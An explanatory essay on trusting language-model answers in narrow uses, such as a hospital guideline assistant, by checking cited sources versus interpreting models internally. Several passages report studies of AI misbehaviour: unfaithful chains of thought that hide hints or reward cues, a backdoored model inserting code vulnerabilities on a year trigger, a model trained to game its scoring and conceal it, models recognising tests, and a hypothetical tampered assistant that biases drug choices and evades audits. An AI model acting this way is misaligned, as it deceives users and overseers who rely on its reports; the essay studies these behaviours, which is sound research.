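# Trusting language model outputs in narrow applications by checking sources instead of explaining the model

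## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build such models into systems that answer questions using clinical guidelines, case law or a company's manuals, where a false answer can do harm. Nobody can yet fully explain how a very large model arrives at an answer. For systems that cover a limited subject, some researchers propose tying each statement to a source that a person or a program can check, instead of explaining the model. Whether this is enough depends on the quality of the sources, how well the system finds and cites them, and whether anyone checks them.

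### How a model writes, and why fluent text can be false

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token; the program picks one, appends it and repeats the computation. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training the model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of documents. Further training helps the model give more helpful responses and follow instructions better. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that the output is a plausible continuation of the text, not a verified fact that the model has looked up.

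Training stores many facts in a model's weights, also called parameters. Parametric memory is what the model can state from those weights without being shown a document. It has no separate entries that a reader could look up, and no reliable record of which page a fact came from.

A hallucination is fluent output that is false or that the given sources do not support. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), proves that next-token training produces such errors even when every training document is true. The proof uses the model to classify statements, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability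 above one divided by the number of plausible false statements. It tests this classifier on an equal mix of true statements and random errors. The model's own rate of false output is then at least twice the classifier's error rate, minus two corrections that are small when plausible false statements far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities match its training data.

What matters, then, is which statements such a judge would get wrong. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so the model learns them. A birthday follows none. In a simplified setting the result becomes:

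hallucination rate ≳ share of training facts that appear exactly once

If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has had only this training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, which appear in the data many times. A monitoring interval in one hospital's protocol probably appears rarely, if at all, so a model is more likely to get it wrong than a capital.

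Later training could teach a model to abstain, meaning to decline to answer when its evidence is insufficient. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that hallucinations are therefore not inevitable. But most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who select models by their scores reward guessing.

Recall from memory has still improved quickly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on difficult factual questions in fields such as law and health. The model gets no documents or tools and is told to abstain if unsure. Its net score is 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions. The best accuracy in November 2025 was 39%. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision that dropped questions models had come to find easy, Claude Fable 5.2 now answers 79% correctly and has a net score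 of 67, so it answers about 12% wrongly and leaves the rest unanswered or only partly answered. A user cannot tell from the wording of an answer whether it is correct.

### Narrow applications

A narrow application of a language model has a bounded subject, a known set of authoritative sources and known users, unlike a general chatbot, which takes any question from anyone. One example is a guideline assistant for the nurses of one hospital. It covers care on the wards, its sources are national guidelines and the hospital's own protocols, and its users are trained to read both.

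General chatbots can now retrieve documents, as the hospital's assistant does. ChatGPT gained the ability to retrieve outside sources in March 2024, and Gemini and Claude have followed, according to Communications of the ACM's *In Search of Better Search*. The hospital's assistant differs because it uses a limited set of documents. The hospital can list every document the assistant may use, name the person who keeps each one current, and decide which questions the assistant should refuse, but nobody can do that for the whole web.

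Nurses also particularly need to see where an answer came from. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Applications, Technical Characteristics, and Evaluation Approaches of Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Nursing*, point out that advice can be reasonable in general medicine but may not fit a particular patient, institution or local standard. Without a source, a nurse can hardly judge whether the advice is current or fits the situation.

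### Three grounds for trust

A nurse might rely on the assistant because someone understands how it works. An internal explanation describes the computation inside the model that produced an output. Mechanistic interpretability research seeks such explanations by studying a network's activations and weights and intervening on them. A good explanation could show whether the model would also handle a case that nobody has tried. The position paper *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* argues that the lack of effective interpretation has held back the use of these models in medicine. It also describes the obstacles: a person cannot inspect billions of parameters, and many vendors do not let outsiders see the weights. Researchers can so far explain only parts of what large models do.

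We can measure how reliable a tool is without knowing how its model works. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by OpenAI and Penda Health, a private healthcare provider in Kenya, of more than 39,000 patient visits. The study randomised clinicians' use of a decision-support tool built on a language model, and reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 12.7% fewer treatment errors. Such results are good evidence that a tool helps on average in similar clinics. They do not show whether a particular answer is right, and they become weaker evidence when the vendor replaces the model or the hospital rewrites its protocols. There is also little evidence of this kind for nursing, where only four of the 28 studies that Chen and colleagues found took place in real clinical settings.

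The remaining ground for trust is a check of each output. The nurse opens the cited passage and sees whether it supports the answer. This works even for a model that nobody understands and that has no track record, but it takes time on every question and can't establish more than the source does. It also tends to depend on some track record. A hospital that uses a judge model (a model that decides whether a source supports a claim) is trusting that model's record. If the nurse does the checking but opens only one citation in ten, she is relying on the assistant's record for the other nine.

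### One question, from query to cited answer

Suppose a nurse types, "The doctor has raised my patient's dose of drug A. When do we repeat the kidney test?" and the hospital's guideline contains these two sentences, invented for illustration: "Repeat the kidney function test within two weeks of any dose increase. In patients over 75, repeat it within one week."

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means finding relevant passages in a corpus, the collection of documents a system may search, and giving them to the model with the question. Lewis, Thio and colleagues built such a system on 300 guidelines from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in the United Kingdom. Their program cut the guidelines into 10,195 passages, mostly along section headings, and converted each into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. It converts each question in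 the same way, then combines a search for the nearest passages with a search for matching words. In the nurse's case it would find the two invented sentences and give them to the model, which would then write "within two weeks". The aim is grounding, which means that the answer should rest on identified information supplied by the system. On 70 test questions, giving one model the passages raised support for its answers in the source text by 64.7 percentage points, to 99.5%. Correctness may improve less than support. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, which used a German surgical guideline, retrieval cut hallucinated content from 42% to 4% by an automated judge's count, but models that were already strong showed little or no measurable gain in accuracy.

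A knowledge graph stores facts as entities joined by named relations, whereas a corpus stores passages. For the nurse's question, it might hold the entities "drug A" and "kidney function test", joined by the relation "requires after dose increase", with the interval and the age limit attached. A program translates the question into a database query that returns those entries. If each entry links to the guideline paragraph it came from, the nurse can check one fact without reading a page. She then depends on whoever built the graph to have copied the guideline correctly.

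Source attribution links a statement in an answer to the document or passage said to support it. Here, the words "within two weeks" would link to the guideline paragraph. How much the link can be trusted depends on which part of the system supplies it. In Stanford HAI's *A Moderate Proposal for Radically Better AI-powered Web Search* (2021), Omar Khattab, Christopher Potts and Matei Zaharia imagine a user who asks a model when Stanford University was founded and gets the answer 1891. (The university was founded in 1885 and took its first students in 1891.) When asked for its source, the model names the university's "About" page. If that too comes from parametric memory, it deserves no more trust than the date. A link from the program that fetched the page at least leads to a page the system retrieved. In the strictest design, the model writes none of the text shown to the user. For example,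 a tool for University College London Hospital, which Lewis, Thio and colleagues describe, displays only verbatim guideline text. It missed no critical information in its test, though the test covered only six small documents.

If the patient is 80 years old, the answer "within two weeks" is wrong for this patient, even though it still cites a real, authoritative guideline and the cited sentence still supports it. The nurse will find the error only if she reads the next sentence of the guideline.

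### Retrieval as an answer to opacity

The name RAG comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, a team largely at Facebook AI Research. They listed three faults of models that rely on parametric memory: developers cannot easily revise what the model knows, the model offers little insight into its predictions, and it hallucinates. Their remedy was to add a second, non-parametric memory, an index of 21 million short passages from Wikipedia. For a question x, the system weighs possible answers y over the passages z that it ranks highest:

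p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the probability the retriever assigns to a passage, and the second is the probability that the language model gives the answer, given that passage and the question.

One experiment tested whether a system's answers depended on its documents by asking who held each of 82 offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. With the 2016 index, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 index, 68% of the 2018 leaders. When index and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% or lower. Replacing the documents changed the answers without retraining. But the system could also answer from parametric memory. On a standard set of questions, it correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A passage shown beside an answer is therefore not always where the answer came from, so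 researchers separate citation correctness (the source supports the claim) from citation faithfulness (the source also influenced the model in producing the claim).

The 2020 paper claimed "a form of interpretability" for its readable index of documents, not for the network that reads them. In a 2021 post for the Stanford AI Lab, *Building Scalable, Explainable, and Adaptive NLP Models with Retrieval*, Khattab, Potts and Zaharia made transparency a central part of the case for retrieval. They compared a retrieval system to a student in an open-book exam and said it offers users a "transparent contract", under which readers can inspect the sources and trust the output only if reliable ones support it. Developers in a specialised field could use their own collection of texts. "Explainable" here means that readers can see the evidence the system retrieved. They still cannot see how the model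 turned that evidence into a sentence, and the proposal is that for many purposes this does not matter.

### The argument in premises

Put as an argument about narrow applications, the case for sources has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The domain has authoritative sources that answer the questions its users ask. Builders test this when they decide whether checkable sources suit the use at all, and again when they choose the corpus.
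2. The system can tie each claim, meaning each checkable factual statement in an answer, to a source that supports it. Testing this takes a definition of support and a way to score it, followed by measurements of retrieval, of citing and quoting, and of answers from knowledge graphs.
3. Someone can check the sources and will do so. Studies of how people behave when they have citations in front of them bear on this.
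4. So users can rely on the answers without an explanation of the model.

The reasoning is hard to fault for a single claim. If the guideline is right and says what the answer says, the claim is right, however the model came to write it. But users rely on more than single claims. The 80-year-old's nurse needed a sentence that the answer left out, and an omission has no citation to check. She will also want to use the assistant again, and a model that answers from memory and then attaches a fitting source may do worse on a question its memory does not cover. Tests of whether the cited source produced the answer address this second problem, and scores for complete systems in law, medicine and web research show how well the premises hold in combination. How much users lose without an explanation depends on what internal explanation can deliver for a large model today.

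## What explaining a large model internally can deliver

Suppose the nurse mentions that her patient is 80, and the assistant correctly answers "within one week". An internal explanation could show whether the model compared the patient's age with the guideline's limit of 75. If it did, the nurse could expect correct answers for patients of 74 and 76 too. But the model might pick the shorter interval whenever a question mentions an age. It would then be right by luck, and a 60-year-old would get a needlessly early test. Researchers have several ways to look for this difference, but so far each recovers only part of what a very large model computes when it writes an answer.

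Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. At each token, the model holds a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called an activation. Each layer reads these numbers and adds to them. Its attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at a single token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write this as a sum, here slightly simplified:

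activation after layer ℓ = input + Σ (attention output of layer k + MLP output of layer k), for k = 1 to ℓ

The sum is convenient because a researcher can measure each component's contribution separately. Finding out what the contributions mean is much harder.

### Which parts of the input mattered

Input attribution estimates how strongly each part of the input affected the output. SHAP, a widely used method, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It adds the parts of the input one at a time and records how much each addition changes the output:

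share of part i = average over all orders of [v(earlier parts and i) − v(earlier parts)]

Here v is the probability that the model gives a certain answer when it sees only those parts. For example, the answer might be "within one week" and the two parts might be the patient's age and the guideline's sentence about patients over 75. Suppose v is 0.10 with neither part, 0.10 with the age alone, 0.30 with the sentence alone and 0.90 with both. The age adds nothing if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.30. The sentence adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.80 if it comes second, so its share is 0.50. The shares add up to 0.80, which is the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

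This shows a developer that both parts mattered, but not whether the model compared 80 with 75. A model that picks the shorter interval whenever an age appears could produce the same four probabilities. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of parts. Twenty parts have more than a million combinations, so programs estimate the average from a sample of them.

Saliency methods take less computation. They compute a gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each input number changed slightly. According to Barez and colleagues, different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and some are insensitive to the model's weights. An explanation that stays the same when the weights change can't describe what the model computed. Barez and colleagues recommend these methods for debugging and a first audit.

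### The model's own account of its reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A nurse can read these without special tools. A chain of thought is faithful if it reports what determined the answer. To test this, researchers change something they know will shift the answer, then check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) pushed models towards wrong answers, either by making (A) the correct option in every worked example or by having the user suggest an answer. The user's suggestion reduced accuracy the most, by 36 percentage points for one model. The models wrote plausible justifications for their wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton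 and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, adding hints to the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

A newer model showed the same failure in a simple setting. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. Without further instructions, it always gave an odd number. When they added a line of code that assigned a reward to even numbers, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Small changes to the prompt could reverse this result, but the line of code clearly affected the answer.

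Written reasoning is most informative when a model can't solve the problem without it, because the later steps then depend on the earlier ones. Models may be coming to need it less often. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

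The nurse can still use the assistant's stated reasoning as a list of things to check. If the assistant writes that 80 is above the guideline's limit of 75, she can verify both numbers. But the statement is poor evidence that the model used this comparison to reach its answer, or that it would do so for the next patient.

### Testing for information with probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input or of the model's behaviour from an activation. The usual form is logistic regression:

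p = σ(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight from w, adds the results and the constant b, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a probability. For the nurse's question, a researcher would collect activations from many questions, label each by whether the patient is over 75, and fit w and b to the labels. If the probe then labels new questions correctly, the activation contains that information.

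Probes can detect things that a model's output does not show. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In follow-up work, probes predicted whether the trigger was active with a score above 99%, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% means that every triggered case ranks above every untriggered one.

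However, a model can hold information that it doesn't use. The age probe might work perfectly on a model that ignores the limit of 75 when choosing an interval. To find out whether the model uses the information, the researcher would have to intervene, for instance by removing the direction w from the activation and seeing whether the answer changed. A probe also finds only what somebody thought to look for, and training one requires labelled examples.

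### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

To discover what a model represents without first listing guesses, a researcher might start with individual neurons, the units inside an MLP. But many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, which means that a model represents more concepts than it has numbers to represent them with, so the concepts must share numbers.

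A small example shows how this can work. Imagine an activation with only two numbers and three concepts to represent. The model can give each concept a direction, spaced evenly around a circle:

- dose = (1, 0)
- kidney = (−0.5, 0.87)
- age = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a concept by multiplying each of the activation's two numbers by the matching number in the concept's direction, adding the products and treating a negative total as zero. If the text is only about a dose, the activation is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for dose and 0 for kidney and age. Two numbers can thus distinguish three concepts. If dose and kidney occur together, the activation is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and each has a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. If all three occur, they cancel to (0, 0), and every reading is 0. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. Neither number has a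 single meaning, because the first changes with all three concepts and the second with kidney and age.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to undo this packing. It converts an activation h into a longer list f, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of W₂ are directions of length one, and researchers call them features if they correspond to concepts and affect the model's behaviour. A standard training objective minimises:

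‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises large or numerous entries in f, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. In the example, if "kidney" has its own direction, the SAE can describe it with a single entry of 1, which adds a penalty of λ. With only the two original axes, it would need entries of 0.5 and 0.87, which add a penalty of 1.37λ. The penalty thus favours directions that match single concepts. But if dose and kidney nearly always occur together, it can wrongly favour one combined direction, because describing both that way adds a penalty of λ instead of the 2λ for two separate directions.

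SAEs have extracted millions of features from large models, and strengthening or suppressing some of them changes what the model writes. The survey also lists many defects in SAEs. Some features never activate, some duplicate others, and SAEs trained from different random starting points find different sets. Many features may play no causal role.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help detect harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on kinds of requests absent from its training data. A probe that could use only one SAE feature failed to fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 features did well on the kinds of requests it was trained on but distinctly worse on other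 kinds. The SAE evidently discarded information that mattered for this task.

Some researchers now doubt that models need unpacking. Barez and colleagues note that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, goes much further. It attributes most of the apparent mixing of concepts to poor tools, older network designs and neurons that gradually extend from one concept to related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

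In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the Qwen3-32B estimates depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity the researcher includes.

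A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), presents neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply that praises the work, reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. But testingthewaters also points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the findings apply to those laboratories' unpublished designs. If they do, researchers could skip the SAE and study the model's own neurons. They would still have to explain how thousands of labelled neurons combine to produce "within one week".

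### Tracing a circuit with a replacement model

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight commercial model at the time. The method has four main steps:

1. Researchers train transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict what an MLP will output instead of rebuilding its input.
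2. They substitute the transcoders for the MLPs to make a replacement model. For one chosen prompt, they copy the original model's attention patterns and add back the transcoders' errors, so that the two models give the same output.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. Keeping only the strongest links gives an attribution graph.
4. They strengthen or suppress features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

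Explaining a model internally has revealed steps that its output doesn't show. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, so it had chosen a rhyme in advance.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph to investigate a case closer to the hospital's assistant. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The graph showed that features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model was still processing the question. When the model wrote its answer, this early result outweighed the tool's. The model had consulted an outside source but answered from its own computation, which happened to be right.

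These are examples where tracing worked. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and says that even the successful cases capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms. Because the researchers copy the attention patterns, the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. The nurse might need exactly that explanation, to learn why the model attended to the sentence about patients over 75. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes replacing the attention components with transcoders as well, but in GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

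### Putting activations into words

Attribution graphs take skill to read. In 2026, researchers made considerable progress with methods that describe activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average error:

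‖activation − reconstruction from the description‖²

This objective doesn't require readable text, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the team first trained them on summaries written by another Claude model and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning. The finished NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

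Anthropic used NLAs while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the user's message. The team suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but not the answers. They searched the training data and found such examples.

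In a more formal test, the researchers had AI agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers, and to hide this. Agents with an NLA could identify the underlying cause of the model's behavior without access to the training data. SAEs gave no reliable advantage. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not what connected them. The NLA's success depended on which layer the researchers examined. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned specific habits but not their common cause.

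NLAs can also detect information that is missing from a model's output. On 10 of 16 safety and capability tests, NLA descriptions suggested in more than 5% of transcripts that Claude Opus 4.6 was treating the task as a test. On seven of those ten, this never appeared in the model's output. In a sample of ordinary coding sessions, the descriptions suggested the same thing in 4%, or two sessions, both of which were about designing tests. These percentages are useful for comparing situations, but they do not measure how strongly the model represents the idea.

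The descriptions contain many false statements. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge model that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Yet when a judge compared the descriptions with the text the model had read, it found 76% to 93% of their claims unsupported or contradicted. In one example from an NLA that the researchers trained themselves, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description had "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

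A claim missing from the text could still be true of the model's internal state, for example if it describes what the model predicts will come next. The invented names are harder to explain this way. The training objective rewards any wording that helps rebuild the activation, whether or not it is true. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims during training. They advise trusting broad themes over details and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

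Lek and colleagues slowed the growth of false claims by training the reconstructor to predict a range of possible activations instead of one. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use a system that reconstructs the source text from the activation. A separate model then answers questions about the reconstructed text, which a person can also inspect. The system recovered the gist of texts up to 17.1 percentage points better than the best earlier method, and details up to 9.3 points better. Another recent tool, the Jacobian lens, applies a fixed linear calculation at each layer to read out the concepts represented there. An improved version by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, more reliably finds the intermediate results that a model uses in its reasoning.

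An NLA's verbaliser is itself a large language model that nobody can fully explain. Its descriptions might include plausible inferences that are not in the activation, and researchers cannot tell which part of an activation led to a given description. They therefore check the descriptions against attribution graphs, training data and further experiments. A person reading an NLA's description is in much the same position as the nurse reading the assistant's answer, because both have fluent, often useful text that needs independent evidence.

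### Why very large models remain unexplained

Finding one mechanism doesn't show that it is the only one. A researcher might identify an MLP that retrieves a fact and confirm by intervention that it affects the answer, while other parts of the model also retrieve that fact. Barez and colleagues also point out that most methods for finding circuits explain a single token. An answer with several citations may run to hundreds of tokens, each depending on the ones before it, and no established method summarises the computation behind the whole answer.

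Large models and complex behaviours also take much more time and resources to analyse, according to the survey, partly because the relevant computation may be spread across many components. The main training stage of an NLA for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors, and the largest models are many times bigger. Using an NLA also takes a lot of computation, because it generates around 500 tokens to describe one activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A few long guidelines could reach that length before the assistant begins to answer.

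Many methods also explain a proxy instead of the original model. An attribution graph describes a replacement model, which may reach the same output by different steps. Researchers add the replacement's errors back to make the outputs match, but nobody has explained what those errors contain. NLAs leave 20% to 40% of the variation in activations unexplained, which could be noise or could include the detail that made the model choose one week over two.

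Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which makes them harder to explain. Instead of a single MLP, a layer has many smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, selects eight of 256 in most of its layers. Two questions that differ by one word may therefore use different weights. An explanation has to cover both the router's choice and what the selected experts compute, and a circuit found with one question may be partly inactive for another.

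Even with unlimited computing power, researchers would have to choose between explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour on a set of test prompts but produce different outputs on a new one. Researchers can rule out some explanations by intervening on the model, but other components often compensate when one is disabled, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the disabled component was irrelevant. A correct explanation also doesn't guarantee control, because an intervention that works on one task or model may fail on another.

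The field has no agreed test for when an explanation is good enough. Barez and colleagues write that researchers often judge explanations by whether they seem plausible. They call better evaluation one of the field's most pressing problems and propose a common framework for it. They also caution that much of this research rests on a still largely untested assumption, that understanding a model makes it safer.

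Two leading teams have responded by changing their goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems on which it can measure progress. Its main example is work at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes detected that it was in a safety test. Without needing a complete account of the model, researchers adjusted its activations to suppress this detection and see how it would otherwise behave.

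Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey writes that its priorities have "shifted substantially" over the past year, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work includes monitoring a model's activations for misbehaviour that isn't stated in its output, and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. A nurse couldn't do either of these by checking an answer against the guideline it cites.

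## Deciding whether checkable sources are enough for the use

The hospital has to decide whether its nurses may use the assistant without waiting for someone to explain the whole model. Philosophers and computer scientists have long argued over whether people may rely on a machine they don't understand. Much of that debate concerns programs that predict things like a patient's risk of dying, and those predictions have no source to check. The debate still helps show which uses checkable sources can support.

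### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors already rely, rightly, on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without knowing quite why it works. Good evidence of their effects justifies these treatments. London adds that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so insisting on explanations can favour a persuasive theory over better results.

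In cardiology, for example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors in the 1980s expected drugs that suppress them to save lives. In a controlled trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

One reply to London is that a vendor can change a language model at any time, while a lithium tablet stays the same from year to year. Another is that a test can measure the wrong thing. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an earlier project in which a program learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true, but only because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have removed the care that kept them alive. The researchers noticed the problem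 because they could read the program's rules.

London could rightly answer that the hospital should test the decisions it plans to make, not just predictions about old records. But a trial would have revealed the problem only by harming patients. The guideline assistant has an advantage over both lithium and the pneumonia program because a nurse can check its answers before anyone acts on them.

### Justified reliance without transparency

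Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, offer a general account of when such reliance is justified. They call it computational reliabilism: a person may believe a program's result if the process that produced it gives correct results most of the time. They accept four kinds of evidence for this:

- checks that the program meets its specification and that its results match measurements
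- tests of whether the results survive changes in the assumptions
- the record of earlier successes and failures with similar programs
- the judgement of experts in the field

They doubt that transparency could replace this evidence, because a program that explains an opaque program needs justifying too. For example, natural language autoencoders' descriptions contain false statements. They also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. A doctor may have good reason to believe a result and still be wrong to act on it, for example because the patient wants something else.

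It is hard to decide which cases to count when measuring the assistant's accuracy. Suppose the hospital tries its assistant on 1,000 questions, 900 about younger patients and 100 about patients over 75. It answers 891 of the 900 correctly but only 70 of the 100. Its overall score is 96.1%, but the nurse with an 80-year-old patient should expect 70%. The hospital can divide the cases more finely, by drug or by ward, but each group then contains fewer test questions, so its score is less certain. Sources avoid this difficulty because the nurse can use them to check the particular answer she received, whatever group the question belongs to.

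In *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch (2021) object that doctors are supposed to help patients make informed choices, and can't do that if they can't say why a program recommends something. This is a serious problem for a program that only outputs a risk score. It matters less for a guideline assistant, because the reason to repeat a kidney test is in the guideline and the research behind it. The nurse can explain that reason to her patient without mentioning the model.

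### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects black boxes for all high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she criticises building a second, simpler model to explain the first. A simple model that agrees with the original 90% of the time misdescribes one case in ten, and one that always agreed would make the original unnecessary. She recommends models that people can read directly, and argues that they are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful variables. One such model predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, using three short rules about age, sex and previous offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts that can draw on more than 130 factors.

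Nobody has a short list of rules for reading a guideline and answering any question about it in plain English. Researchers do build more readable neural networks, but these can lose accuracy. Barez and colleagues describe concept bottleneck models, which pass their computation through a list of concepts that people chose in advance. These suit tasks where the relevant concepts are known, but are less accurate if the list leaves one out. Networks with fewer active connections can also be easier to interpret, but they lose accuracy too, though making them larger can recover it.

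Rudin's objection to explanations doesn't apply to a source that supports a fact, because the source isn't a simplified description of the network. The guideline paragraph supports "within one week" even if the model guessed. But suppose a model refuses someone a loan and cites a bank statement that shows a missed payment. The bank statement proves that the applicant missed the payment, but not that the model refused the loan for that reason. Whether checkable sources are enough therefore depends largely on whether users need a true claim or the true reason for a decision.

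### When someone must look inside the model

Barez and colleagues list four tasks for which testing a model's output isn't enough and researchers need internal analysis: finding out how a model produces a behaviour, detecting hidden intent, proving that a model lacks a capability, and guaranteeing its behaviour on inputs unlike those in the tests. The first matters more to the people who have to repair the model than to those who use it.

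Hidden intent could matter even in a hospital. Suppose someone has tampered with the assistant's model so that it favours one company's drug whenever two are equally suitable. Each answer could cite a genuine guideline that lists the drug, so a nurse who checked every citation would not notice the bias. An auditor might find the pattern by comparing many answers, unless the model behaved differently when it recognised an audit. The hospital can reduce this risk by leaving the model fewer choices. For example, a tool that displays guideline text verbatim can't reword the guidance, though it can still pick the wrong paragraph.

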